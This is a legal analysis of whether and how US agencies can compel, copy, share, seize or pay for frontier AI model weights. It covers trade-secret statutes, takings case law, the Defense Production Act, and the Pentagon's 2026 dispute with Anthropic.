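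Judges do not accept every restriction a developer proposes. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another copyright case, Meta wanted to limit the plaintiffs to five paper copies of its source code. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the limit as unnecessary, partly because the plaintiffs already had to log who read the copies and keep them locked away. Courts still take the risk of theft seriously. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a case in which a court ordered an AI developer to produce training data and required an updated security protocol to protect the data from cyber breaches.

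An agency does not have to adopt these arrangements, but it may prefer them to taking a copy of the weights, because it would not need to store the weights securely and the developer would have a weaker argument that the demand is unreasonable.

### What officials may do with a copy

Once an agency has the weights, several statutes restrict what officials may do with them. Each has exceptions, and none reliably lets a developer keep the weights from Congress.

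| Rule | Whom it binds | Main exception | Disclosure to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) | Federal officers and employees, and a few others | Another law authorises the disclosure | The text has no separate rule |
| Freedom of Information Act, Exemption 4 (5 U.S.C. 552(b)(4)) | It lets agencies refuse public requests but does not oblige them to | The agency may choose to release the material, unless another law forbids it | The exemption is no ground for refusing Congress |
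| DPA section 705(d) (50 U.S.C. 4555(d)) | Anyone | The president finds that withholding is contrary to the interest of national defense | The text has no separate rule |
| Export-control statute (50 U.S.C. 4820(h)) | The Commerce Department, with separate limits on committees and congressional auditors | The commerce secretary finds that release is in the national interest | A committee with jurisdiction can obtain the information on request |

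Under the U.S. Code's *Trade Secrets Act*, which is separate from the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secret without legal authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. According to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived Department of Justice manual for prosecutors, the government must prove the employee knew the information was confidential. The Act covers some private-sector employees on assignment to an agency but does not mention ordinary contractors. An agency that sends weights to an outside testing company should therefore require the company by contract to keep them confidential. Because the Act forbids only disclosure, an agency would not violate it by running the model for its own work.

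Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* notes that the Act forbids only disclosures "not authorized by law", so a future statute requiring AI transparency could authorise officials to release what the Act now protects. Congress would probably have to write such a statute very broadly for it to cover a complete weights file.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, so a competitor could request a copy of any weights the agency holds. Exemption 4 allows the agency to refuse if the material is a trade secret or confidential commercial information that it obtained from someone outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner keeps it private and provides it under an assurance of privacy. The law firm Baker Botts therefore advises companies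 to seek explicit assurances. It also cites a 2023 appeals court ruling that a company does not forfeit this protection by making general promises of transparency.

Exemption 4 allows but does not require the agency to withhold the weights. The Trade Secrets Act usually forbids their release. If officials decide to release them anyway, the developer can ask a court to overturn the decision as unlawful, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). The case would be harder if the agency fine-tuned its copy, because the new weights would be partly the government's own work. The developer could still argue that releasing them would reveal most of what it had supplied.

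Once a developer has asked for confidential treatment under section 705 of the DPA, anyone who wilfully discloses the information, including a contractor, commits a crime that carries the same maximum penalty as refusing a demand. The section does not specify whether giving the file to another agency counts as disclosure. A paragraph that Congress added in 1953 and repealed in 1992 barred a price-control office from disclosing certain information "either to the public or to another Federal agency". The government could argue that Congress used explicit words when it wanted to stop agencies from sharing information with each other.

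The export-control statute is more permissive about sharing within the government. Officials must give information relevant to enforcement to other agencies that enforce export controls, and may share enforcement information with other departments "on a case-by-case basis". BIS might therefore obtain weights in an investigation and pass a copy to a department that had no power to demand them. The sharing clause does not limit what the recipient may do with them, though the developer could object that military use has nothing to do with enforcing export rules. The developer would have trouble getting a court to hear that objection, because the statute exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies.

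Congress can obtain weights from an agency more easily than a competitor can. The D.C. Circuit explained in *Owens-Corning* that the FTC may not refuse Congress documents containing trade secrets, and that courts may not delay the handover to give the owner notice. Judge Patricia Wald, who dissented in part, stressed that this applies to formal requests by Congress or its committees, not to requests from individual members. Under the export-control statute, a committee's chair or its senior minority member can request the material. The committee may not disclose confidential material further unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

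### Whether a handover ends the secrecy

Giving one agency a confidential copy of the weights should not end trade-secret protection. Rival developers learn nothing about the weights, and a company that obeys a lawful order has not been careless with its secret. The company should still ask for confidential treatment in writing, mark the file and send it encrypted. If it does none of this, a defendant in a later theft suit could argue that it had not taken reasonable measures to protect the weights.

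Each further copy makes the trade secret harder to protect. If the agency hires a rival AI company to test the model, and the rival agrees to keep the weights confidential and use them only for testing, the weights legally remain a trade secret. But the rival's engineers may learn things they cannot easily forget, and if they later used that knowledge, the developer would struggle to prove it. The agency's own use creates a similar risk. If thousands of officials and contractors can send prompts to the government's copy, one of them could distil it by training another model on its outputs, and the developer would not have the logs that help it detect distillation on its own service.

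If the weights are released publicly, however, competitors can download and run them, and trade-secret protection ends. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, which Musser discusses, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have forced tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. One judge in the majority reasoned that public disclosure destroys a trade secret completely. The Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), so a developer might have a claim for compensation after a public release, but it could not make the weights secret again.

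Hackers could cause the same loss by stealing the agency's copy and posting it online. A company that knowingly used the stolen file for profit could face a fine of up to three times the secret's value, including the development costs it avoided. The official whose weak security let the hackers in would probably face no penalty under the Trade Secrets Act or section 705, because those statutes punish people who knowingly or wilfully disclose information.

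## Weights as property

If secrecy does not keep the weights from an agency, the developer may argue that they are its property. It could claim that officials have no power to take them, or that officials must pay for them. Either claim can succeed without the other. If Congress authorised a seizure, the government could still owe the developer compensation, and a president who offered to pay in full would still need legal authority to seize the weights.

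### Statutes that allow seizure

Congress has passed several laws that let the president take or control private property for national security. One has expired, and the others apply only in particular circumstances.

| Power | When it applies | What the president may take or control | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title II (expired in 1953) | An urgent defense need that officials could not meet on fair terms | Equipment, supplies, component parts, and what was needed to make or run them | Just compensation |
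| Defense orders (50 U.S.C. 3816) | A company refuses or fails to fill an order for the armed forces | "any plant, mine, or other facility" of that company | Fair and just compensation, as rental |
| Industrial mobilization (10 U.S.C. 4882) | War or imminent war, and a refusal to fill an order | A plant that makes military supplies or could readily do so | A fair rental |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (50 U.S.C. 1702) | A declared emergency over a foreign threat | Property in which a foreign country or national has an interest | The text has no payment rule |

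Only the expired requisition power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) covered ordinary goods wherever their owner kept them. Officials could have tried to use it to requisition a model as a component of a military computer system. The parts of the DPA still in force give the government no general power to take title to property.

Section 3816 is the broadest of the surviving powers over American companies. It dates from the Selective Service Act of 1948 and appears in the U.S. Code under the heading *Utilization of industry*. To use it, the president must first order "articles or materials" from a company with a facility capable of producing them. Congress must already have authorised their purchase exclusively for the armed forces. If the order would cost more than $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of continuous session. The text also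 lets either house block the order, but the Supreme Court held one-house vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

The company must give the order whatever precedence the president sets. If the two sides cannot agree on a price, the company must deliver anyway and collect fair compensation later. If it refuses or fails to deliver on time, the president may take "immediate possession" of its facility and operate it. Anyone who wilfully disobeys the order risks up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

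An order for model weights might fail at the start. If civilian agencies used the same model, the government would have trouble showing that Congress had authorised buying the weights exclusively for the armed forces. The developer would also dispute whether a file is an article or a material. Section 4882 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Industrial mobilization*, does not require the same prior approval from Congress, but the president can use it only "in time of war or when war is imminent".

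### Whether a plant includes its files

Officials who took over a developer's data centre under section 3816 would get the building and its machines. No court appears to have decided whether they would also get the weights stored there.

A developer would point out that plants and mines are places, and that courts usually read a general phrase such as "other facility" in line with the specific words before it. The government would reply that the president may take a facility to "operate it", and nobody can operate an AI data centre without a model. An army that seizes a munitions factory can use the machine tools and drawings it finds inside. By the same reasoning, officials could probably run the weights for as long as they held the data centre. Their power to copy the weights and install them at a military base is much more doubtful. Section 3816 calls the payment for a facility "rental",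 which suggests a temporary occupation rather than a transfer of title.

Courts have disagreed about similar words before. In 1944 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the seizure of properties belonging to the retailer Montgomery Ward, under a wartime law that covered plants, mines and facilities producing articles useful to the war effort. A trial judge ruled that the law did not cover retailers. An appeals court disagreed in 1945, interpreting "production" to include distribution, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling as moot after the government returned the properties. The case would help an agency argue that a data centre is a facility, but would help less in arguing that a file of weights is one, because everyone agreed that Ward's shops and warehouses were physical places.

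Section 3816 also covers only the facilities of the company that received the order. If the developer rents its servers, the data centre belongs to a cloud host that has not refused an order. The president could place a separate order with the host, but the host may have no right to supply the developer's model. Even a successful seizure of one building would be a poor way to get exclusive custody of the weights, because the developer would still have any copies it kept elsewhere. Officials would also need the decryption keys to use the copy they found.

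### Property with a foreign interest

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 statute behind most American sanctions, covers intangible property as well as buildings. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. IEEPA then lets the president block, regulate or compel dealings in "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest".

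Blocking leaves title with the owner, who cannot use or transfer the property without a licence. The president can also compel a transfer. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld orders that made American banks send frozen Iranian assets to a federal reserve bank. But IEEPA lets the government confiscate property outright only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from foreign people, organisations or countries that took part.

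An American developer's weights do not obviously meet the foreign-interest requirement. Many developers have foreign investors, but a shareholder owns shares in a company, not its assets. Officials could answer that IEEPA covers "any interest", which courts have read broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), an appeals court let the government freeze an American charity's assets because foreigners had a beneficial interest in them, although the charity held legal title. A foreign customer that had paid for its own fine-tuned version of a model would give officials a better argument than a foreign shareholder would, but only for that version.

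The developer could also cite a February 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court affirmed a ruling against tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA (Fed Circuit Blog, *Recent Supreme Court Activity*, 2026). The decision suggests that the justices will not read new powers into the statute merely because the president has declared an emergency, though it concerned taxes on imports and did not settle what the president may do with property. IEEPA also exempts some informational materials, so a developer could argue that the statute does not cover weights.

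### Seizure without a statute

A president who found these statutes too narrow might claim a power to seize the weights under the Constitution alone. President Harry Truman claimed such a power over steel mills in April 1952, when a strike threatened production during the Korean War. He ordered the commerce secretary to take possession of most of the country's mills, and the companies' managers kept running them under government direction.

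In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold an injunction against President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. Truman's role as commander in chief did not allow him to seize private property at home to keep production going.

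Congress had given Truman two routes, the DPA's requisition power and the original version of section 3816, and the government admitted it had not met the conditions of either. Only one of those routes remains today. If a president seized weights without following it, a court would probably see the seizure as contrary to the will of Congress. Justice Robert Jackson described presidential power as weakest in that situation, in a concurring opinion that later courts have often followed.

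*Youngstown* does not help a developer that faces a valid subpoena or another demand authorised by statute, but the developer may still argue that the government has to pay.

### Trade secrets and the duty to pay

Weights are very probably property, as trade secrets, under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, so the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay for taking them. It is harder to say whether a particular demand amounts to a taking.

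To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to register them with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which required submitting each product's formula and the results of expensive health, safety and environmental tests. Monsanto objected when the agency proposed to publish some of this data and use it to judge competitors' applications. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Supreme Court's ruling depended on what the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each item.

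Before 1972, the pesticide statute did not address disclosure and the Trade Secrets Act did not amount to a promise of secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation that the agency would keep its data secret. From 1972 to 1978, the statute let companies mark data as trade secrets and barred the agency from publishing it. Disclosing data submitted in that period could be a taking, because it would break an explicit assurance of confidentiality. In 1978, Congress opened the health, safety and environmental data to the public. A company that submitted such data afterwards knew the terms and received a valuable registration in exchange, so it could not claim a taking.

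Unlike Monsanto after 1978, a developer that hands over weights under a subpoena gets no registration or other benefit in return. If it requests confidentiality under section 705 of the DPA, it also has an express statutory assurance against disclosure, but not against the agency's own use of the weights.

Congress could weaken the developer's position by creating a licence for frontier models and granting it only to developers that hand over a copy of their weights. Musser notes that scholars disagree about such arrangements. Some think a company has no claim if the government never promised secrecy, while others argue that the government may not require a company to give up a constitutional right to get a licence.

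### How courts judge regulation of trade secrets

In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court applied the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Under that test, courts consider the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. A separate rule requires payment whenever a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of property, but the Court developed it for land and might not extend it to trade secrets.

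The judges who struck down the Massachusetts tobacco-ingredient law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) disagreed about whether this rule covers trade secrets. Judge Bruce Selya thought it should, because publication destroys them. The other judge in the majority confined the rule to land but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test anyway. The court struck down the law instead of leaving companies to sue for money because Massachusetts had provided no way for them to claim compensation.

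The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, was much less sympathetic to trade-secret owners in *Stolfi*. Oregon requires drug makers to report their reasons for certain price rises, and officials may publish reported trade secrets if the public interest requires it. Officials had never published one, but the drug makers' trade association argued that every such publication would be a taking. The court disagreed, because drug companies work in a heavily regulated industry and know Oregon's terms before they sell there, and because officials might publish only part of a secret and leave most of its value intact.

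A developer could distinguish its weights on several grounds. Frontier AI has a much shorter history of regulation than medicine, and the secret would lose most of its value if an agency published the complete file. The developer might also have trained the model before any law gave notice that it would have to disclose the weights. The *Stolfi* approach could also change. On 22 June 2026, the Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views on whether to hear the drug makers' appeal. According to Morgan (2026) in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, the Court goes on to hear roughly 70 to 75 percent of such cases.

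### xAI's suit against California

xAI has already brought a takings claim over AI trade secrets, though not over weights. It sued on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013, the California law on training data. Developers of generative AI must publish a summary covering at least 12 topics, such as where their datasets came from, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The law covers models released since 2022.

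The day after suing, xAI published a brief summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that the company still faced a credible threat of enforcement and could therefore sue. But on 4 March 2026 he refused to suspend the law, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive, only that differences between datasets matter commercially. The judge accepted that datasets might in principle be trade secrets, so xAI could return with more specific evidence.

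xAI's appeal has had a discouraging start. At the Ninth Circuit's hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

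Developers could infer little about demands for weights from a loss for xAI, since a weights file plainly contains a secret. But an agency that takes the file in confidence publishes nothing, so the developer could not argue, as xAI does, that the government has destroyed the secret.

### Physical takings and copies

Owners have a stronger claim when the government physically acquires their property. Courts treat such an acquisition as a taking in itself (a "per se taking"), without weighing the *Penn Central* factors.

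*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) applied this rule to raisins. A federal price-support programme required growers to give up part of their crop, 47 percent in one season. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though growers might receive a share of any profit when the government sold the raisins. It also rejected the argument that handing over raisins was a fair condition of selling the rest. The government could have limited sales without automatically owing compensation, but it had to pay for the raisins it took.

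In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court extended the rule to temporary access. California let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court found a per se taking because the state had removed the farms' right to exclude people. It made exceptions for isolated trespasses, searches lawful under older legal principles, and access the government reasonably requires in return for a benefit, such as a safety inspection under a licence.

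*Valancourt Books v. Garland* (2023) is the closest of these cases to a demand for a copy of model weights. Federal law required publishers to deposit two copies of each copyrighted work, and the Copyright Office demanded hundreds of books from a small publisher under threat of fines. The D.C. Circuit held that this was a taking of the physical copies. The publisher received nothing in return, since it would have held its copyrights without depositing any books.

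The government would reply that the developer still has its own file. It made a similar argument in March 2026, when drug companies challenged Medicare's price negotiation programme. According to IPWatchdog's *U.S. Government Says SCOTUS Should Skip Pharma Companies’ Challenge to Medicare Negotiation* (2026), the government argued in its brief that there was no physical taking because the programme did not "compel the surrender" of property, and owners kept their rights to possess it and give it away. A developer would also keep those rights in its original file, but the demand would compel it to surrender a copy.

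*Monsanto* is the developer's best answer to the objection that it still has its own copy of the weights. The EPA's use of the test data left Monsanto's files intact, and the company could still use them to develop new products. The Supreme Court considered this irrelevant to the economic impact because the data's value lay in the competitive advantage of exclusive access. *Valancourt* also helps, because the court found that demanding two copies of a publisher's books was a taking even though the publisher could print more. But that demand was for physical books that cost money to make, whereas a developer loses no physical object unless it has to supply the drive.

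As with the question whether copying is a seizure, the result may depend on whether a court looks at possession of the file or at the right to exclude others. In its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Oregon drug case, xAI argues that the right to exclude is decisive because trade secrets get their value from exclusion, just as land does in *Cedar Point*. It also argues that the Court relied on *Penn Central* in *Monsanto* only because it analysed every takings claim that way at the time. The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, treated *Monsanto* as the governing precedent and applied the *Penn Central* factors.

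Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that xAI can show a per se taking, partly because public disclosure destroys a secret without transferring it to the government. If the government instead obtains a confidential copy of the weights, the secret survives and the government acquires a working model. That looks more like an appropriation than anything California's law requires, but no court appears to have held that copying a digital file is a per se taking.

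### Testing, free use and exclusive custody

The government's duty to pay would probably depend on what it did with the weights. If an agency took a confidential copy, tested it for dangerous abilities on an isolated computer and deleted it a month later, the per se rule would be unlikely to apply. The agency would compare the testing to a lawful search or inspection, and the Supreme Court held in *Hurtado v. United States* (1973) that the government does not ordinarily have to pay for evidence that people have a legal duty to provide.

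The *Penn Central* factors also favour the agency. The developer loses no sales, and a company that makes a potentially dangerous product should expect the government to investigate it. If hackers stole the copy, the economic loss could be enormous, but to prove a taking, the developer would generally have to show that the government intended to invade the property or that the loss was the direct and probable result of an authorised act. An agency's carelessness might meet neither condition, though the developer could argue that theft was a probable result of storing a frontier model on a badly protected server.

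The developer has a much better claim if the agency keeps the copy and uses it to avoid paying for access. Suppose the agency spends $100 million a year on access, obtains the weights through an investigation, installs them on its own servers and cancels the contract. The developer could cite *Horne* and *Valancourt* to argue that this is a per se taking, but it would have to persuade the court to extend those cases to digital copies.

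The developer might also win under *Penn Central*, where the Supreme Court said it had often found takings when the government acquired resources for its own public functions. The developer also had good reason to expect payment, since the agency had been paying. The economic impact is less certain. Courts usually compare what the owner lost with what it has left, and $100 million is a small part of a large developer's revenue. *Monsanto* suggests that losing exclusive access matters even if the company keeps other uses for its information, but the agency could answer that it does not compete for the developer's other customers.

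If the government took exclusive custody, it would almost certainly have to pay. If officials removed every copy, they would physically appropriate the model, and *Horne* would apply with little need for analogy. The developer would also satisfy the *Penn Central* test, since it would lose all income from the model and could not have expected the government to confiscate it. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court found a taking where the government possessed a coal mine for about five months in 1943, even though the owner's staff continued to run it.

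The government might order the developer to stop using the weights instead of removing the files, which could achieve the same result at a much lower cost. During the Second World War, officials closed gold mines to free up workers and equipment for more useful mining. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the owners had no right to compensation. The government had never occupied or used the mines. A developer ordered to stop using its weights would have to rely on the *Penn Central* factors or ask a court to extend the rule on total loss from land to weights.

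Officials could also argue that they acted in an emergency. Musser notes that the government does not always have to pay for property it takes in an emergency. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), for example, the Supreme Court denied compensation to oil companies whose facilities in Manila the army had destroyed so that advancing Japanese forces could not use them. That precedent would fit a case where the government deleted a model that was about to cause a disaster, but not one where it kept and used the model.

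### Money instead of an injunction

A developer that proves a taking will usually get money rather than the return of its weights. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court refused to block an authorised taking for public use when the owner could sue for compensation afterwards, and it confirmed this in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). Under the Tucker Act, a developer has six years to sue the federal government in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears takings claims above $10,000, and the agency can keep its copy of the weights in the meantime.

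The developer can get an injunction if no law authorised the taking, as the steel companies did in *Youngstown*. A developer that wins on this ground may recover the weights but have no takings claim for the period when the government held them, because the Tucker Act generally covers only takings by officials acting within their authority. It can argue in the alternative that the taking was authorised and requires compensation, but the two claims may belong in different courts.

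*Horne* and *Valancourt* show another way to stop a demand. In both cases the government backed its demand with fines, and the courts let the owners challenge it without first handing over the property and suing for its value. A developer facing a fine under a new weights-deposit law could try the same approach. This would be less likely to work against a subpoena from an established investigation, because a judge could enforce the subpoena and leave the developer to seek compensation later.

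Congress can make an injunction less likely by creating its own system for setting compensation. The pesticide law sent disputes over the use of companies' data to arbitration, and the Supreme Court in *Monsanto* expected companies to go through arbitration before suing for any remaining compensation. Musser recommends a similar system for AI, because courts are less likely to strike down a law that offers payment.

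### What the weights are worth

Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller at the time of the taking. Frontier developers rarely sell their weights outright, so a court would have few comparable sales and would have to estimate the value some other way.

If the government used a copy instead of paying the developer, the court could start with the lost contract. A contract worth $100 million a year would have brought in $150 million over a model's remaining 18 months of useful life. If the developer would have spent $60 million of that on computing and support, its lost profit is $90 million. The government might argue that the agency would have moved to a cheaper model within a year. The developer could claim more if the agency's copy exposed the developer's secrets to contractors who worked for rivals.

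If the government took exclusive custody of the weights, the court could estimate all the profit the model would have earned before the developer replaced it. It could also estimate the cost of training an equivalent model, plus the profit lost during training. Both figures depend heavily on timing, because a model that leads the market in January may have several better competitors by summer.

If the government returned the weights after six months, it would owe something closer to rent, and perhaps also compensation for lost customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the army had taken over an Omaha laundry for most of the Second World War. The Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation for the laundry's customer routes as well as its building and machines, because the owner could not serve its customers while the army held the laundry. A developer could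 likewise claim for customers who moved to a rival and did not come back.

Courts measure the owner's loss, not the government's gain. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a tugboat, the Supreme Court held that the government need not pay for value created by its own urgent wartime demand. The government therefore might not owe a developer the billions of dollars that a model could be worth to the military in a crisis. Measuring the owner's loss can also reduce an award to nothing. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), a state programme used the interest on small client deposits held by lawyers and other professionals to pay for legal aid. The Court assumed that this was a taking but held that the state owed no compensation, because the clients could not have earned any net interest themselves. Similarly, if an agency copied a developer's weights, tested them in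 secret and then deleted them, a court could agree that the copying was a taking and still award the developer no money.

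## Weights as a product or service the government can order

If a developer refuses to sell an agency a frontier model for everyday military work, the president may be able to compel the sale under Title I of the Defense Production Act. Officials have long used Title I to get faster delivery of things companies already sell, which would include access to a hosted model. Their legal case is much weaker if they order the weights themselves from a developer that sells only access.

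### Priority, acceptance and allocation

Congress set out the main powers in section 101 of *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. The president may require a company to put contracts he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense ahead of its other work. To assure that priority, he may require "any person he finds to be capable of their performance" to accept such contracts. He may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate.

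Rozenshtein calls priority the Act's workhorse and notes that the government regularly uses it to buy software and IT services. The government has used the broader powers less. Officials rationed aluminium and copper during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

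The defense secretary cannot exercise all of these powers alone. A 2012 executive order divided them among six departments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024). The defense secretary received authority over water, and the Commerce Department received everything outside water, food, energy, health and civil transport, which includes AI. Commerce lets the Pentagon place rated orders for programmes that the defense secretary has approved in writing, and suppliers must generally accept these orders and perform them ahead of other work. To allocate a developer's services, the Pentagon would need Commerce or the president to act.

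A rated order must carry a priority rating and a specific delivery date. The supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject it, or 10 if the order has the higher of the two ratings. In an emergency, the agency can demand an answer within six hours. Willfully refusing to obey a valid order is a crime, with the same maximum penalty as refusing a demand under section 705.

The supplier may refuse on a few grounds, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) lists. Three could help an AI developer:

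- The buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
- The order is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

A supplier may use these grounds only if it does not discriminate among customers, and Commerce can direct it to accept the order anyway.

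Allocation orders have no such list. *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company that cannot fully comply to explain why and do as much as it can. However, Commerce's rules reserve allocation for cases where priority orders cannot meet defense needs or would severely disrupt the economy for a long time. They also require Commerce to spread the burden fairly among suppliers, which makes allocation an awkward way to deal with one uncooperative developer.

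### Whether the definitions cover weights

The priority clause covers any "contracts or orders" except employment contracts. The allocation clause covers only materials, services and facilities. Commerce's regulations apply the same limit to rated orders, so a developer could cite the definitions in the U.S. Code to contest either kind of demand.

| Term | Statutory wording | Hosted access | Weights file |
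|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | "products, and items of supply", among other things, and "technical information or services ancillary to the use of" them | Weak fit, because the customer receives only answers | Arguable |
| Services | "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" various activities, including "other national defense programs" | Strong fit | Poor fit for the file, better for the work of installing it |
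| Facilities | "all types of buildings, structures, or other improvements to real property", and services relating to their use | Covers the data centre and perhaps its computing capacity | Poor fit |
| Critical technology item | "materials directly employing, derived from, or utilizing a critical technology" | Weak fit, for the same reason as materials | Possible, if weights are materials and the president designates the technology |

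Hosted access is easy to classify as a service, because a developer that runs a model for a military analyst is making an effort needed for a national defense program.

The government's simplest argument is that a weights file is a product. The software that runs the model and the instructions for using it would then be the ancillary technical information. This reading is more natural than treating the weights as ancillary to the hosted service. The developer could answer that the statute's list, which includes raw materials, commodities and components, describes physical goods. It could add that Congress mentioned digital assets when it meant to cover them, since the definition of critical infrastructure includes systems "whether physical or cyber-based". The government's regular use of the Act to buy software weakens that argument.

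Officials could also frame the demand as one for services by ordering the developer to install and maintain the model on a government server. The definition of services covers work incidental to the "delivery, or use" of an industrial resource, and industrial resources include materials, services and processes. A court would probably not reject an order merely because weights are digital.

Section 101 restricts the president's control over the "general distribution of any material in the civilian market". Before exercising that control, he must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the military's needs cannot otherwise be met without hardship to civilians. Weights are hardly scarce in the ordinary sense, because anyone who holds the file can copy it. But an order for one government copy would not affect civilian distribution. The restriction would matter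 more if officials tried to decide which private customers could have a model, although the government could reply that hosted access is a service and the restriction mentions only materials.

### Hegseth's threat to Anthropic

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) unless the company agreed to the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Pentagon still wanted terms allowing "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work as well.

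Rozenshtein wrote the next day that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind. Anthropic would not have had to deliver its weights, whether Hegseth wanted only a new contract or also a retrained Claude.

Anthropic did not give in, and Hegseth issued no order under the Act. He instead designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended to keep a supplier out of defense work. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because a DPA order would imply that the military needed Anthropic's technology. No court had to decide what Title I allows, so the legality of each possible demand still depends on the text and lawyers' arguments about it.

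### Priority access to the existing service

Suppose the Pentagon places a rated order for a fixed amount of daily access to a developer's hosted model, starting on 1 March. Other customers will notice only if the developer lacks the computing capacity to serve everyone, in which case it must serve the Pentagon before customers without rated orders. The developer must also use rated orders to obtain any extra servers or cloud capacity it needs to fill the order, and its suppliers must do the same with their own suppliers.

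The government would say that it is buying the ordinary product and taking priority over other customers. The developer has little answer to this, because it sells the service every day and cannot claim otherwise. If it cannot start by 1 March, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It may also insist on its usual terms. It cannot charge the Pentagon more than it charges for comparable orders, but the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that suppliers need not give rated orders better terms.

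If the developer has to delay work for a private customer, another section of the Act protects it from liability for damages that result from obeying the order.

### The same model without use limits

The developer's usual terms become the main issue if the Pentagon wants the same model without restrictions on its use. The government would argue that the product has not changed, since the weights and capabilities are the same and only the contract differs. It could add that "terms of sale or payment" covers matters such as price and delivery, not what a buyer does with a product afterwards.

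The developer would reply that its usage policy is part of the service. On that view, it doesn't sell an unrestricted model to anyone, so it can refuse the order as one for "a service not performed". It can also refuse on the ground that the buyer won't accept its regular terms, because the policy binds every other customer. This second argument would be weaker if the developer had already relaxed the policy for some customers, since it must not discriminate among them.

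Commerce could remove both grounds by directing the developer to accept the order. It could also try an allocation order, relying on the statute's words "upon such conditions". The developer would point to Commerce's allocation rule, which forbids a supplier to change its terms after receiving an order and so seems to imply that the earlier terms still apply. But that rule restricts suppliers and does not clearly stop Commerce from setting conditions.

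Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees that the question is open but thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favours the government. Commerce's limits on when it may allocate reduce that advantage, at least while the Pentagon can buy suitable models from other companies.

### Delivery of the weights to government servers

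If the Pentagon orders the weights themselves, the outcome may depend on what "supply" means. The government would say that the developer already supplies the model and that the order only changes where it runs. It could cite a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Commerce and Foreign Trade* under which changing the shipping destination does not turn an existing rated order into a new one. The developer would answer that it has never shipped anything and that it sells what the weights produce, much as a power company sells electricity without selling its power stations.

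A developer that trains a model, keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells only access has produced the weights for its own use, which is a ground for refusing an order. If it has filled no orders for the weights in two years, it can reject an ordinary rated order unless Commerce intervenes.

Anthropic makes Claude available through Amazon's cloud, so officials could argue that it already supplies weights to another company. Anthropic could reply that Amazon helps deliver the service and has not bought the model. The answer would probably depend on the contract between Anthropic and Amazon, as it would with a demand sent to a cloud host.

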